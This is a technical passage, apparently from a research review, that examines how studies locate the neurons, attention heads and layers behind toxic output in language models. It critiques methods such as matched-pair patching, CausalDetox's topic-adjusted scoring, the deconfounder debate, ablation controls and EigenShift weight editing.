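ParaDetox is a better starting point for toxicity because its neutral sentences are paraphrases of its toxic ones. An invented pair would be "this damn bus is late again" and "this bus is late again". Pairing controls for topic even in a simple comparison of averages, since the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences within pairs. A politics detector that is active on 74% of hostile prompts and 26% of civil ones in an unpaired collection would show a difference of 0.48 there, but none on perfectly matched pairs.

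Beniwal and Singh used such averages to choose layers in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on both the paired ParaDetox and the unpaired RealToxicityPrompts. Their appendix doesn't show how much topic distorts localisation, because it reports different models for each dataset, and either the model or the dataset could explain a difference in the results. For Qwen2.5 on ParaDetox, the signals are strongest in MLP layers 1 to 5. For Phi-2 and Gemma-2-2B on RealToxicityPrompts, the early layers stand out in both attention and MLP blocks, while the late signal is in the MLP blocks in Phi-2 and in the attention blocks in Gemma. Comparing the same model on both datasets would test the effect of topic directly, because a layer that stood out only on the unpaired data might reflect topic rather than toxicity.

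They must have had the data for the comparison, since they ran all five models on both datasets. One result hints that the selected layers differed between datasets. Strongly scaling down the chosen MLP layers of Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity from 8.9 to 10.9 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 13 to 135 on ParaDetox. But the texts used to measure perplexity also differed, so this isn't proof.

The layer score adds up raw differences, which tend to be larger where activations are larger. Even with paired prompts, a layer or block type can therefore rank highly just because its activations are large. Dividing each neuron's difference by its standard deviation would prevent this.

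For their second method, which edits weights, Beniwal and Singh used ParaDetox pairs throughout. They chose layers by measuring how strongly the model's uncertainty about the next token depended on each one, and picked those where toxic and neutral sentences differed most. They then changed the last weight matrix *W* of each chosen block:

*W*′ = *W* − α · *δk*ᵀ / ‖*k*‖²

Here *k* is the average activation entering the matrix on toxic sentences, *δ* is that average minus the average on neutral sentences, and α sets the strength of the edit. For MLP blocks, Beniwal and Singh first convert *δ* to the dimensions of the output. The edit changes the output for an input *h* by −α*δ*(*k* · *h*)/‖*k*‖². They argue that it corrects toxic inputs, which resemble *k*, and leaves neutral inputs unchanged because they are orthogonal to *k*.

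That second part is unlikely to hold with paraphrases, because the two sentences in a pair say almost the same thing and so should have similar activations. If the averages differ by 10% of the length of *k*, a typical neutral input still receives at least 90% of the correction. The edit then pushes civil and hostile text away from toxicity by nearly the same amount. This may still reduce toxic output, but it does not precisely remove the source of the toxicity.

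As already described, PolyGuard's unsafe rate for TinyLlama fell by 6.4 percentage points after MLP edits and rose by 4.6 after attention edits. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same mismatch, with a fall of 5.6 points and a rise of 3.6. Beniwal and Singh infer that MLP layers hold the more direct toxic associations. They suggest that disturbing attention triggers refusals, which PolyGuard counts as unsafe. If so, the higher unsafe rates after attention edits do not reflect more toxic output.

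Chance could also account for some of these changes. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 completions per condition. With about 40% of completions flagged, the difference between two samples of that size has a standard error of about 3 points. Unedited Llama's rate was 37.8% in one experiment and 39.8% in another. The two reductions are about two standard errors from zero, and the two increases are less than that. The difference between editing MLP blocks and editing attention blocks is less likely to be due to chance. It is 11 points in TinyLlama and 9.2 in Llama, which is more than two standard errors even if each edit had its own baseline sample.

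### What a matched pair leaves open

Rewriting a sentence in civil language often changes its length, which is a problem because patching copies activations position by position. In the example, "moronic" shifts every later word, so the activation saved for "voted" might be patched into the position of "for". Researchers have several partial solutions. *Deneb-Vritra* patched names only where both versions had the same number of tokens, which covered 86% of cases. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matched fixed headings in the two prompts and interpolated between them, which requires a rigid template. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) copies activations only up to the length of the shorter text. For toxicity, the best solution is often to substitute a neutral word with the same number of tokens. For example, "My elderly neighbour" can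 replace "My moronic neighbour", although this introduces age as a new difference.

Matched pairs also cover only hostile prompts that someone can rewrite civilly. Removing the hostility from "this damn bus" is easy, but a sentence whose whole point is contempt for an ethnic group has no civil version with the same meaning. If writers can produce counterparts for 800 of 1,000 hostile prompts, the results apply only to those 800, and the other 200 are probably concentrated in a few topics.

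Patching between civil and hostile prompts also misses any component that makes the model abusive after either kind, because its activation is the same on both. Finding such a component requires pairs of civil prompts in which one leads to abuse far more often than the other.

The last difficulty is that patching puts the model into states it never reaches by itself. When a researcher inserts one hostile activation into a civil run, each activation is realistic on its own, but no prompt produces the combination. This is another form of the positivity problem, since recorded runs never contain that combination. The indirect effect is defined in terms of such states, but the model never encountered them in training, so its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it produces toxic text in normal use.

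The problem is worse with cruder interventions. Setting an activation to zero may give the component a value it never takes on any text, which *reward-lens* specifically warns about. Closely matched prompts reduce the risk because the two runs differ so little.

A researcher can measure the remaining effect of mixing two runs by patching in an activation from a second civil prompt, such as a paraphrase of the first. This should leave toxicity unchanged. If toxicity rises from 5% to 9%, up to 4 of the 10 points in the original example may come from mixing runs rather than from hostility. The researcher can also compare the later layers' activations in patched and ordinary runs. If the patched activations are much further from those of any ordinary run than ordinary runs are from each other, the patch has probably disrupted the model.

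### Auditing the pairs

A few badly matched pairs can bias the estimate considerably. In the earlier example, changing the topic raised toxicity by 6 percentage points and adding hostility raised it by 2. If 20% of the pairs also switch to the more provocative topic, the average effect is 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 points, and more than a third of it comes from topic.

The audit begins with a written record of every pair, listing the words that changed, the intended difference and any unintended ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which compares ratings of similar prompts, is a useful model. It notes the key difference in each pair and which prompt should count as more harmful, then checks whether people's ratings agree. For toxicity, raters who don't know the study's purpose would score both prompts for hostility. Pairs whose scores barely differ, or differ in the wrong direction,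 should be dropped.

Other raters then assign each prompt to a topic from a written list, with the insults masked and the pairs shuffled so that they cannot guess which prompts belong together. Narrower topics make the test stricter. If "crime and safety" were a single topic, for example, a prompt about firearms would match one about burglar alarms. When the two prompts in a pair receive different topics, the writer should revise them. One way is to keep the object and change the requested action, as in "exploit vulnerabilities" and "identify vulnerabilities". *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses this method for political pairs, asking for a factual explanation of a named event or institution in one prompt and for advocacy in the other. It also includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about competitive games, which help to identify components that respond to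 the word alone.

The researcher next compares the hostile and civil prompts in length, number of tokens, punctuation, and use of words such as "you". Any consistent difference is a rival explanation for every component the study finds. If civil prompts are two tokens shorter on average, for example, the researcher can repeat the analysis on pairs of equal length and check whether the ranking of components stays the same.

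The model should then complete both prompts in every pair many times, and someone should label the completions for toxicity and, separately, for refusal. If the hostile prompts mostly produce refusals, patching will find the parts of the model that drive refusal rather than toxicity. A pair that shows no difference in toxicity provides little evidence about sufficiency, but dropping all such pairs limits the conclusions to prompts on which the model already produces toxic output. The study should report the number of pairs dropped, their topics, and the number of hostile prompts that nobody managed to rewrite.

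Finally, the researcher needs pairs that change only the topic, with both prompts civil or both equally hostile. Patching between them measures how strongly each component responds to topic. A component with a large effect on the hostility pairs and almost none on the topic pairs is a good candidate for a source of toxic output. If it has large effects on both, it may carry information about both hostility and topic, or the hostility pairs may still differ in topic. Repeating the analysis on only the pairs that passed the strictest topic check would help distinguish these explanations.

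## Inferring topic as a hidden variable from activations

Using topic labels or matched pairs means someone has to define the topics or write the pairs. In *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues instead treat topic, meaning and style as one hidden variable that influences every attention head, and they infer it from the heads' activations. If prompts about immigration shift hundreds of heads together, that shared shift should reveal the topic without a label.

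They infer the variable with a variational autoencoder (VAE). One neural network, the encoder, compresses the activations into a short list of numbers, here 32, and another, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the activations from them. The models they tested typically have 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 32 numbers have to summarise about 1,000 heads. This favours factors that make many heads vary together. In one passage of the paper, the VAE compresses all the heads' activations jointly, but in another it seems to be trained on one head's output. Only the joint version fits the idea of a shared variable, because you can't tell from one head's output what it has in common with the others.

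### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a head can be on or off and a completion is either toxic or civil. Each prompt then belongs to one of four groups, depending on what the model would write with the head on and with it off. The shares here are invented.

| Head off | Head on | Share of prompts | Role of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | Toxic | 20% | Necessary and sufficient |
| Toxic | Toxic | 10% | Not necessary |
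| Civil | Civil | 65% | Not sufficient |
| Toxic | Civil | 5% | Prevents toxicity |

If the head is on for half the prompts in each group, the three probabilities are:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a toxic completion written with the head on would have been civil with it off: 20 / (20 + 10) = 67%.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a civil completion written with the head off would have been toxic with it on: 20 / (20 + 65) = 24%.
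- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all prompts whose completion is toxic with the head on and civil with it off, which is 20%.

Wang and colleagues take these definitions from *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2024), which extends Pearl's original definitions, which were for on/off causes. Wang and Jordan wanted image summaries that capture what determines a label. A dog's face is sufficient for the label "dog", but grass isn't, even though it often appears in dog photographs.

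Average toxicity rates give only a lower bound on the PNS. In the table, 30% of completions are toxic with the head on and 15% with it off. The 15-point difference is the PNS of 20% minus the 5% of prompts where the head prevents toxicity. The bound is exact only if no such prompts exist.

Wang and colleagues use the bound because they consider it infeasible to observe the counterfactuals that the exact PNS requires. But an analyst could run each prompt with the head on and off, always taking the most probable token to remove randomness. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) describes a similar approach for a hate-speech classifier, changing words in the input and measuring how the prediction changes.

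### How CausalDetox scores a head

Wang and colleagues fit a linear model for each head, where *y* is the toxicity label, *z* the head's activation and *c* the list of 32 numbers:

*y* = β₀ + β · *z* + γ · *c* + error

For text *i*, let *a*ᵢ = β · (*z*ᵢ − average *z*) and *b*ᵢ = γ · (*c*ᵢ − average *c*). The head's score is

(1 / 2σ²) · Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ² + 2*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is how far the head's activation moves the text's predicted toxicity from the average, and *b*ᵢ is how far the hidden variable moves it. The squared term is large for a head that moves the prediction a lot in either direction. The product 2*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ is positive when the head and the hidden variable move the prediction in the same direction. Dividing by σ², the variance the model leaves unexplained, favours heads whose models fit well. The formula omits a constant, so the score can rank heads but is not a probability.

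The hidden variable *c* is supposed to remove the effect of topic on a head's score through β. If *c* records topic exactly, a head that only detects topic adds nothing to the prediction, so its β and score are zero.

### ParaTox and the steering experiments

To get sentence pairs that differ in toxicity but not in meaning, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called ParaTox. They started with 6,514 sentences from ToxiGen and 14,200 from Implicit Hate, which includes indirectly hateful text. They had Vicuna-13B paraphrase each sentence twice, once politely and once toxically, because the Llama models they tried refused too often. Vicuna produced a usable toxic version for 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences and 99.57% of the Implicit Hate sentences. Wang and colleagues removed empty and irrelevant paraphrases, but they don't report checking that both versions in a pair have the same topic. They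 also used ParaDetox, a dataset in which people wrote the civil versions.

The main baseline was inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method from 2023. ITI trains a probe on each head and selects the heads whose probes best distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. As the model generates text, ITI adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average activation on toxic text towards its average on non-toxic text. CausalDetox steers in the same way but selects heads by their PNS scores. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on LLaMA-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, and measured toxicity with Detoxify.

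CausalDetox reports "up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction" than the baselines. This matches the result for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, where the average Detoxify score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.4559 without steering, 0.4345 with ITI and 0.3811 with CausalDetox. The difference between ITI and CausalDetox is 5.34 percentage points. Relative to the unsteered model, ITI lowered the score by 4.7% and CausalDetox by 16.4%.

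CausalDetox had the lower score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.025 on average. That consistency is more convincing than the largest gap, which depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues tried six combinations of steering strength and number of heads for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox. Two beat the reported ITI score by about 0.053, and the other four ranged from 0.023 better to 0.005 worse.

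Two of the paper's authors also rated LLaMA-3-8B's completions of 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 24.0% of the completions toxic without steering, 20.3% with ITI and 18.4% with CausalDetox. The two methods differ by about one completion in 60.

Selecting heads reportedly takes 6 seconds with PNS scores and 27 seconds with probes, which makes PNS 4.5 times faster, not seven times as claimed. This speedup hardly matters in practice, because recording the activations takes about an hour on a GPU.

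Wang and colleagues also masked the selected heads in LLaMA-3-8B, removing their output without any steering. The table shows the Detoxify scores on ToxiGen prompts.

| Heads removed | Chosen by PNS score | Chosen by probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 0.258 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 0.237 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 0.239 |

Removing 36 heads chosen by PNS score lowered toxicity by 16.4% and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Removing 36 heads chosen by probe accuracy raised perplexity to 30.5. These results are evidence that the PNS heads contribute to toxic output, although more than 80% of the measured toxicity remained without them. Wang and colleagues did not remove random heads for comparison, and they did not test sufficiency by inserting the heads' toxic activations into civil runs.

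### Useful for steering, untested on topic

A steering experiment did include random heads. It used a variant of CausalDetox that calculates the steering vector from the 256 stored examples most similar to the prompt. Steering 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B lowered toxicity by 2.1% when the heads were random, 18.3% when they were chosen by probe accuracy, and 30.9% when they were chosen by PNS score. The PNS score is therefore useful for choosing which heads to steer.

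These results don't show that the hidden variable removed the effect of topic. CausalDetox's whole scoring formula differs from ITI's, so the hidden variable may have contributed little or nothing to the gain. The missing comparison is with a PNS score calculated without *c*. If that score selected the same heads, the adjustment would have made no difference.

The adjustment also has little confounding to remove in these data. Both methods chose heads using pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. If the pairs are well matched, topic is unrelated to the toxicity label, and a topic detector scores zero with or without *c*. A harder test would use unpaired text in which hostile sentences are more often about politics.

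Wang and colleagues calculated steering vectors on ToxiGen and used them on other datasets, which is the closest thing to a test across topics. With the ToxiGen vectors, LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity on Implicit Hate was 0.216, compared with 0.214 with vectors from Implicit Hate itself. On ParaDetox, the ToxiGen vectors worked as well as the dataset's own. The vectors are therefore not specific to ToxiGen's subjects. But this experiment did not include ITI, so it can't show that the hidden variable helped.

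In another control, meant to show that pairing matters, Wang and colleagues shuffled the non-toxic examples among the retrieved pairs, and toxicity returned almost to its unsteered level. But their formula averages the differences with equal weights, and shuffling cannot change that average. The result makes sense if they instead drew the non-toxic examples from the whole dataset, which would mix topic differences into the steering vector. In that case the experiment supports matching on topic when calculating the vector, but it still doesn't test the hidden variable.

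### The multi-cause argument and its critics

Wang and Blei (2018) introduced the idea of recovering a confounder from many causes in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*. Suppose researchers want to know how each food in a person's diet affects body fat, an example from *Multiple Causes* (2019). Lifestyle influences both diet and body fat, but nobody has recorded it. Because it influences many foods at once, it creates correlations among them. Wang and Blei's method, the deconfounder, fits a factor model, which explains these correlations through a few hidden variables, and adjusts for them. They argue that a good factor model must capture every confounder that affects several causes, and that researchers can check from the data whether the model is good. For toxicity, the heads are the causes and topic is the confounder.

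Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) disputed the central claim in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, pointing out that correlations among the causes show how the causes relate to each other, not how they relate to the outcome. They gave a short counterexample in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). In a version with heads, two heads are each on for half the prompts, independently of each other. The prompts where exactly one head is on have a high underlying tendency to produce abuse, and this tendency would remain if the heads were changed. The heads are uncorrelated, so a factor model finds nothing to adjust for. But together they predict the tendency perfectly, so their joint effect is confounded.

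D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that even with a correct factor model, the method has a problem whether or not the causes determine the hidden variable exactly. If they don't, the data can't separate the variable's effect on the outcome from the effects of the causes. In his linear example, the data fit the true effects no better than effects of the opposite sign or effects nearly twice as large, and adding more causes did not help. If the causes do determine the variable exactly, each combination of causes occurs with only one value of it, so positivity fails. He proves that without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the effects are identified only if there was no confounding.

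Ogburn and colleagues agree that a factor model controls for confounding under assumptions that Wang and Blei later added. But under those assumptions the hidden variable is an exact function of the causes, so some quantities in the original theorems become undefined. Ogburn and colleagues compare this to asking for the average outcome when *A* = 1 and *A*² = 10.

In a 2019 reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei argue that the foundations of their method are intact. They accept that it assumes no hidden confounder affects only one cause, and that it reduces bias but increases variance. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, consider the method an important contribution but warn that the restrictions needed for identification may severely limit its use.

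Topic is one of the more promising cases for such a method. Ogburn and colleagues accept that factor models can work if the hidden variable is a grouping that affects all the causes and the outcome, such as ancestry in genetic studies. Topic plausibly affects most heads as well as the output. But the theorem for this case also requires each cause to have the same effect in every group. A head that strengthens insults about politics but does nothing in text about gardening would violate this condition.

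### Why attention heads are a difficult case

Both sides accept that the causes must not affect one another, but attention heads do. Ogburn and colleagues mention neurons that make other neurons fire, and Wang and Blei advise against using the method on causally dependent data such as time series. Later heads use the output of earlier heads, so some of the correlation between heads is one head's effect on another. A hidden variable that accounts for this correlation can capture part of an earlier head's effect on the model's output, and adjusting for the variable then removes that part from the estimate.

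Wang and Jordan's theory is also hard to apply here. They assume that no confounder affects both the data and the label, because annotators label each image by looking at it. They use the hidden variable instead to handle pixels so redundant that the data cannot separate their contributions.

Wang and colleagues appear to label the sentences the model reads, not the completions it writes. Editing a head cannot change the label of an existing sentence. Taken literally, every head's PNS for that label is then zero, and the score measures only how well the head detects toxicity. If the labels do describe completions, a head can affect them, but earlier layers can confound the relationship between the head and the label.

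#### A hidden variable that contains toxicity

A VAE trained to capture shared variation can record hostility as well as topic, because an insult may shift many heads at once and tone is the main difference within a ParaTox pair. The table shows how this changes the score for two invented heads, neither of which affects the output. Topic and hostility each take the values −1 and +1, with a correlation of 0.6. Each head's activation is the feature it detects plus noise with a variance of 1. The hidden variable records the same feature with a noise variance of 0.1, and the label is the hostility of the text.

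| Head detects | Hidden variable records | β | Score per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | No adjustment | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Topic | Topic | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hostility | No adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hostility | Hostility | 0.08 | 0.92 |

For the topic detector, the adjustment works as intended, though the noise leaves some confounding. For the hostility detector, β falls by five-sixths but the score nearly doubles, because the product term raises the score when the head matches the hidden variable and the better fit makes σ² smaller. A head that only detects hostility and has no influence on what the model writes can therefore get a high score.

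Wang and Jordan acknowledge a related limitation. If a necessary and sufficient feature is also what makes the data correlated, the hidden variable captures it and their method can miss it. They also found that the results can be sensitive to how they infer the hidden variable. Wang and colleagues used 32 dimensions throughout. They report that *c* is stable when they encode the same texts repeatedly, but a trained encoder always gives the same average for the same input, so retraining the VAE with different starting points and numbers of dimensions would be more informative.

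#### Overlap between the heads and the hidden variable

Scoring one head at a time is easier than estimating the effect of all heads together, because the other heads can reveal the topic while the head being scored still varies. But the VAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and the better it reconstructs them, the less each head varies once *c* is known. If *c* explains 95% of the variance in a one-number activation, only 5% remains for estimating β. Matching the precision available without adjustment would then take about 20 times as many texts, assuming the same residual variance. The problem is worse if the VAE is trained on a single head's output, because *c* then summarizes the same activation that is being scored.

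Wang and Jordan's procedure goes ahead only if the data nearly determine the hidden variable and the activations still vary enough once that variable is known. Wang and colleagues do not report checking either condition. They disclaim full causal identification of the language model, but offer the PNS score as a principled way to select heads if a shared hidden factor exists, and cite the masking test as empirical support. They also warn that the selected heads may differ from the true mechanism if the VAE misses some confounders.

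### What a labelled or an inferred topic requires

| Requirement | Labelled topic | Inferred topic |
|---|---|---|
| It captures the subject | The categories are fine enough and the labels accurate | Subject is among the main things that make heads vary together |
| It excludes hostility | The labeller ignored tone | Hostility does not make many heads vary together |
| It covers other confounders | The analyst has recorded style, length and anything else that matters | The 32 numbers capture every shared influence, and no confounder affects only one head |
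| Activations still vary | Hostile and civil prompts on a topic produce overlapping activations | The hidden variable does not predict each head closely |
| Heads do not distort each other's estimates | Earlier heads do not confound later ones | Heads do not influence one another |

An inferred variable could capture style or sarcasm that no one thought to label, but a labelled topic is easier to check, because people can read the prompts in each category and see what they have in common. The 32 numbers in the inferred variable have no names, so a user cannot tell by looking at them whether they describe subject or tone.

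As with labelled topics, paired sentences can show whether the hidden variable depends on tone. An analyst could train a probe to predict toxicity from *c* and test it on new ParaTox pairs. If the probe does much better than chance, *c* contains information about hostility. A second probe, trained to predict written topic labels from *c*, could show whether *c* contains any information about the subject.

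Another approach, which D'Amour suggests, is to add proxy variables, measurements that the hidden confounder influences but that have no causal link to the outcome or the causes. In his simulation, two proxies stopped the estimates from depending on an arbitrary modelling choice. A different language model's embedding of the prompt could serve as a proxy for topic if the analyst masks the insults first.

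## Testing whether the identified components drive toxicity

Weighting, matched prompts and hidden-variable models all produce a ranking of components. An analyst can test a ranking by suppressing the top components and checking whether the model writes less toxic text. This test can easily mislead, because toxicity also falls when the model changes the subject or stops writing coherent sentences.

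### Suppression on held-out prompts

The analyst first divides the prompts into two sets, keeping matched pairs and near-duplicates together. They rank the components using one set and hold out the other for testing, because among thousands of neurons, some will predict toxicity on any one set of prompts by luck. The analyst then takes the top components from the topic-adjusted ranking and the same number from the top of an unadjusted ranking. On the held-out prompts, they suppress each group in turn and generate several completions per prompt. Labellers who don't know which group was suppressed score each completion for toxicity and for whether it stays on the subject of the prompt.

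The result of the test depends on the value that replaces a component's activation. Setting a topic detector to zero removes information about the subject, while setting it to its average over civil prompts on the same topic changes almost nothing, because the detector is as active on those prompts as on hostile ones. If zeroing a component lowers toxicity and substituting the topic average does not, zeroing probably works by changing the subject.

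The numbers in this table are invented. Half of the held-out prompts are about politics and half are about gardening. The last row gives the range that covers 90% of random groups.

| Components suppressed | Toxic, politics | Toxic, gardening | Politics completions on subject | Politics completions civil and on subject | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 8.0 |
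| Topic detectors | 14% | 5% | 55% | 44% | 8.2 |
| A source of toxicity | 11% | 2% | 94% | 83% | 8.2 |
| Random groups | 18–21% | 4–6% | 92–96% | 73–77% | 8.0–8.5 |

Suppressing the topic detectors lowers average toxicity from 12.5% to 9.5%, mostly because it moves nearly half of the politics completions to other subjects. Those that stay on politics are toxic 20% of the time, compared with 21% before suppression, and the gardening completions are as toxic as before. Suppressing random groups rarely lowers average toxicity this much, and perplexity barely changes when the detectors are suppressed, so without the breakdown by topic they would look like a source of toxicity.

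That 20% can mislead by itself because suppression also affects which completions stay on the subject. The share of completions that are both civil and on the subject avoids this problem. Suppressing the topic detectors lowers that share from 75% to 44%, while suppressing the source of toxicity raises it to 83%. The analyst should also ask the model factual questions about each topic, since a model can keep mentioning politics even when its answers about politics have become much less accurate.

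About 300 completions per condition are needed for a fall from 5% to 2% on gardening prompts to equal two standard errors. Instruction-tuned models leave even less room for a fall. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how a yes-or-no measure fails at such extremes. GPT-2 small answered none of 200 arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but the log-probability of the right answer could still change. For toxicity, the analyst could measure how much more probability the model assigns to a hostile continuation than to a civil paraphrase of it.

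### Random components as a comparison

Huang ranked the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on a task in which the model repeats a sequence of four words, using 100 prompts for the ranking and another 100 to test it. On the test prompts, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. Removing a random head lowered it by 0.029, and removing a random head from the same layers as the top five lowered it by 0.051. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the top five. The layer-matched draws excluded the top five, so those heads were not part of their own comparison group.

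These heads clearly matter, but they may matter for more than copying, since removing them also hurt arithmetic. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, and 7.8% of random draws had an excess at least that large. In a larger run the excess shrank to 0.056, which 27% of random draws matched. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the excess did stand out from the random draws. A group of "toxic" components could likewise beat every random group on held-out prompts because all of the model's writing depends on them.

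Huang could draw 1,000 random groups with little computation by averaging the effects of heads removed one at a time. But suppressing a whole group at once requires new completions for every random group. With *B* random groups, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random groups.

The code must also suppress only the head being tested. In GPT-2, a matrix at the end of the attention block mixes the heads' outputs. Huang audited existing code and found that it set a slice of the block's output to zero after this mixing, which removes a small part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution. The effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

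Randomly chosen control components should match the identified ones in layer and activation size, because suppressing a component with large activations disrupts the model more. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) used such controls for both neurons and attention heads in studying why models refuse fewer harmful requests when they can call software tools. Its outcome measure was the harm projection, not toxic text. The harm projection is how far the model's activation lies in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

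In all 56 comparisons across seven models, groups of 200 to 8,000 selected neurons lowered the harm projection more than random neurons matched for layer and size of contribution. For attention heads, the random group had the larger effect in 6 of 28 comparisons. In Qwen3-32B, four random heads had a larger effect than the four selected for ordinary conversation, by 1.41 standard deviations.

The selected neurons' perfect record against random ones is partly due to the selection rule, which picked neurons by how much they wrote along a similar harm direction. Rodríguez and colleagues also drew only one random group per comparison, so an unusual draw could decide a result, and they warn that other heads may compensate for the missing ones. Even with these caveats, a study of toxic heads cannot assume that its selected heads outperform random ones. Random neurons also beat the ones selected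 for conversation at every group size in an eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, which uses only some of its MLP units for each token.

Sometimes no fair comparison group exists. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of heads involved in copying repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, this group contains 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so a control group matched by layer had to share 222 heads with it. Suppressing the original group removed 97.1% of the measured benefit from repetition, and suppressing the overlapping control removed 90.5%. Suppressing a group of equal size drawn from the remaining heads removed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, suppressing random heads removed 63.5% to 97.1% of the benefit, so the test could not distinguish the chosen heads from random ones. Testing a small group of components avoids both problems.

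### Ablation strength and apparent self-repair

Setting an activation to zero sounds like one intervention, but its strength varies from prompt to prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure it with matched prompts:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Here *v* is the inserted value, *m* is the midpoint between the activations on the two prompts, and Δ is the activation on the other prompt minus the activation on this one. A dose λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the other prompt's value.

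Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on each of three hostile prompts and 0, 2 and 5 on their civil partners. On a scale where a dose of 1 is the hostile activation and −1 is the civil one, setting the neuron to zero gives doses of −1, −2 and −11. The most extreme dose falls on the third pair, where the neuron barely distinguishes hostile from civil text, so a fall in toxicity there could easily come from disrupting the model. The analyst should therefore try several doses between 1 and −1. An effect that appears only below −1 is weak evidence about what the neuron normally does.

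When other components seem to compensate for a missing one, researchers call it self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this is not a reaction to the removal. They studied how four instruction-tuned models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They set these core neurons to different doses and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the correct answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a line:

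*E*(λ) = *a* + γλ

γ was negative in 52 of the 68 units. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights because they oppose the core neurons' signal in the unmodified model and oppose it less as it weakens. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This supports a smooth response over a backup that switches on at a threshold, although other smooth curves could also fit. The study covers only one-word answers, so counterweights may behave differently when a model writes whole sentences.

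Suppressing a component will understate how much it contributes to toxicity if another part of the model counteracts it. Suppose a model's toxicity rate is 2% without a certain component. The component adds 10 percentage points, but another part of the model subtracts 4 while the component is active, so the rate is 8%. Suppressing the component lowers the rate to 2%. This 6-point drop correctly measures the effect of suppressing the component in this model, but it is smaller than the 10 points the component itself adds.

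### Detecting toxicity and producing it

A component can respond strongly to hostile text because it detects hostility, and the model may use this information to avoid producing hostile text. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue that neuron-based methods confuse such detectors with the units that generate toxic text. They also consider single neurons unreliable indicators of toxicity. On Wikipedia comments, single-neuron scores averaged an AUROC of 0.547 across four models, compared with 0.633 for whole-layer classifiers. In Llama-3.1, 18.6% of neurons scored above 0.5 and only 7.1% above 0.55.

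These results show that 0.5 is far too low a threshold for calling a neuron an expert on toxicity. Most neurons should score near 0.5 if only a few matter, so the results don't show that the best neurons are unstable. Testing stability would require scoring the neurons on two separate sets of comments and comparing the rankings. Huang did this with heads and found a correlation of 0.974 between the two rankings.

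The small number of neurons scoring above 0.5 is also odd, because neurons that can't distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones should score above and below 0.5 equally often. Comment length, another possible confounder, could explain this. If toxic comments are shorter and the score uses each neuron's highest activation, as in the method of Suau and colleagues, toxic comments give a neuron fewer tokens on which to reach a high value.

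EigenShift, the method that Shaik and colleagues propose, edits only the final matrix *W*, which converts the model's last vector *h* into a score for every possible next token. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits this calculation into separate directions:

*Wh* = Σᵢ σᵢ*u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *h*)

Each direction *v*ᵢ measures one aspect of *h*, *u*ᵢ determines which tokens it raises or lowers, and σᵢ sets its strength. Shaik and colleagues average *v*ᵢ · *h* separately over toxic and non-toxic tokens in the model's own completions. They pick the directions with the largest difference between the two averages and multiply each one's σᵢ by a number below 1.

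They compared this with the damping rule of Suau and colleagues on RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of completions that were toxic, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | Damping rule | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 11.1% (6.2) | 3.6% (19.3) | 4.7% (9.8) |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 9.9% (6.3) | 6.8% (8.3) | 4.7% (9.9) |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.8% (22.1) | 8.1% (20.6) | 8.0% (22.0) |
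| MPT-7B | 11.1% (6.8) | 2.8% (7.7) | 2.3% (6.9) |
| Falcon-7B | 9.7% (9.0) | 2.9% (10.3) | 3.2% (9.3) |

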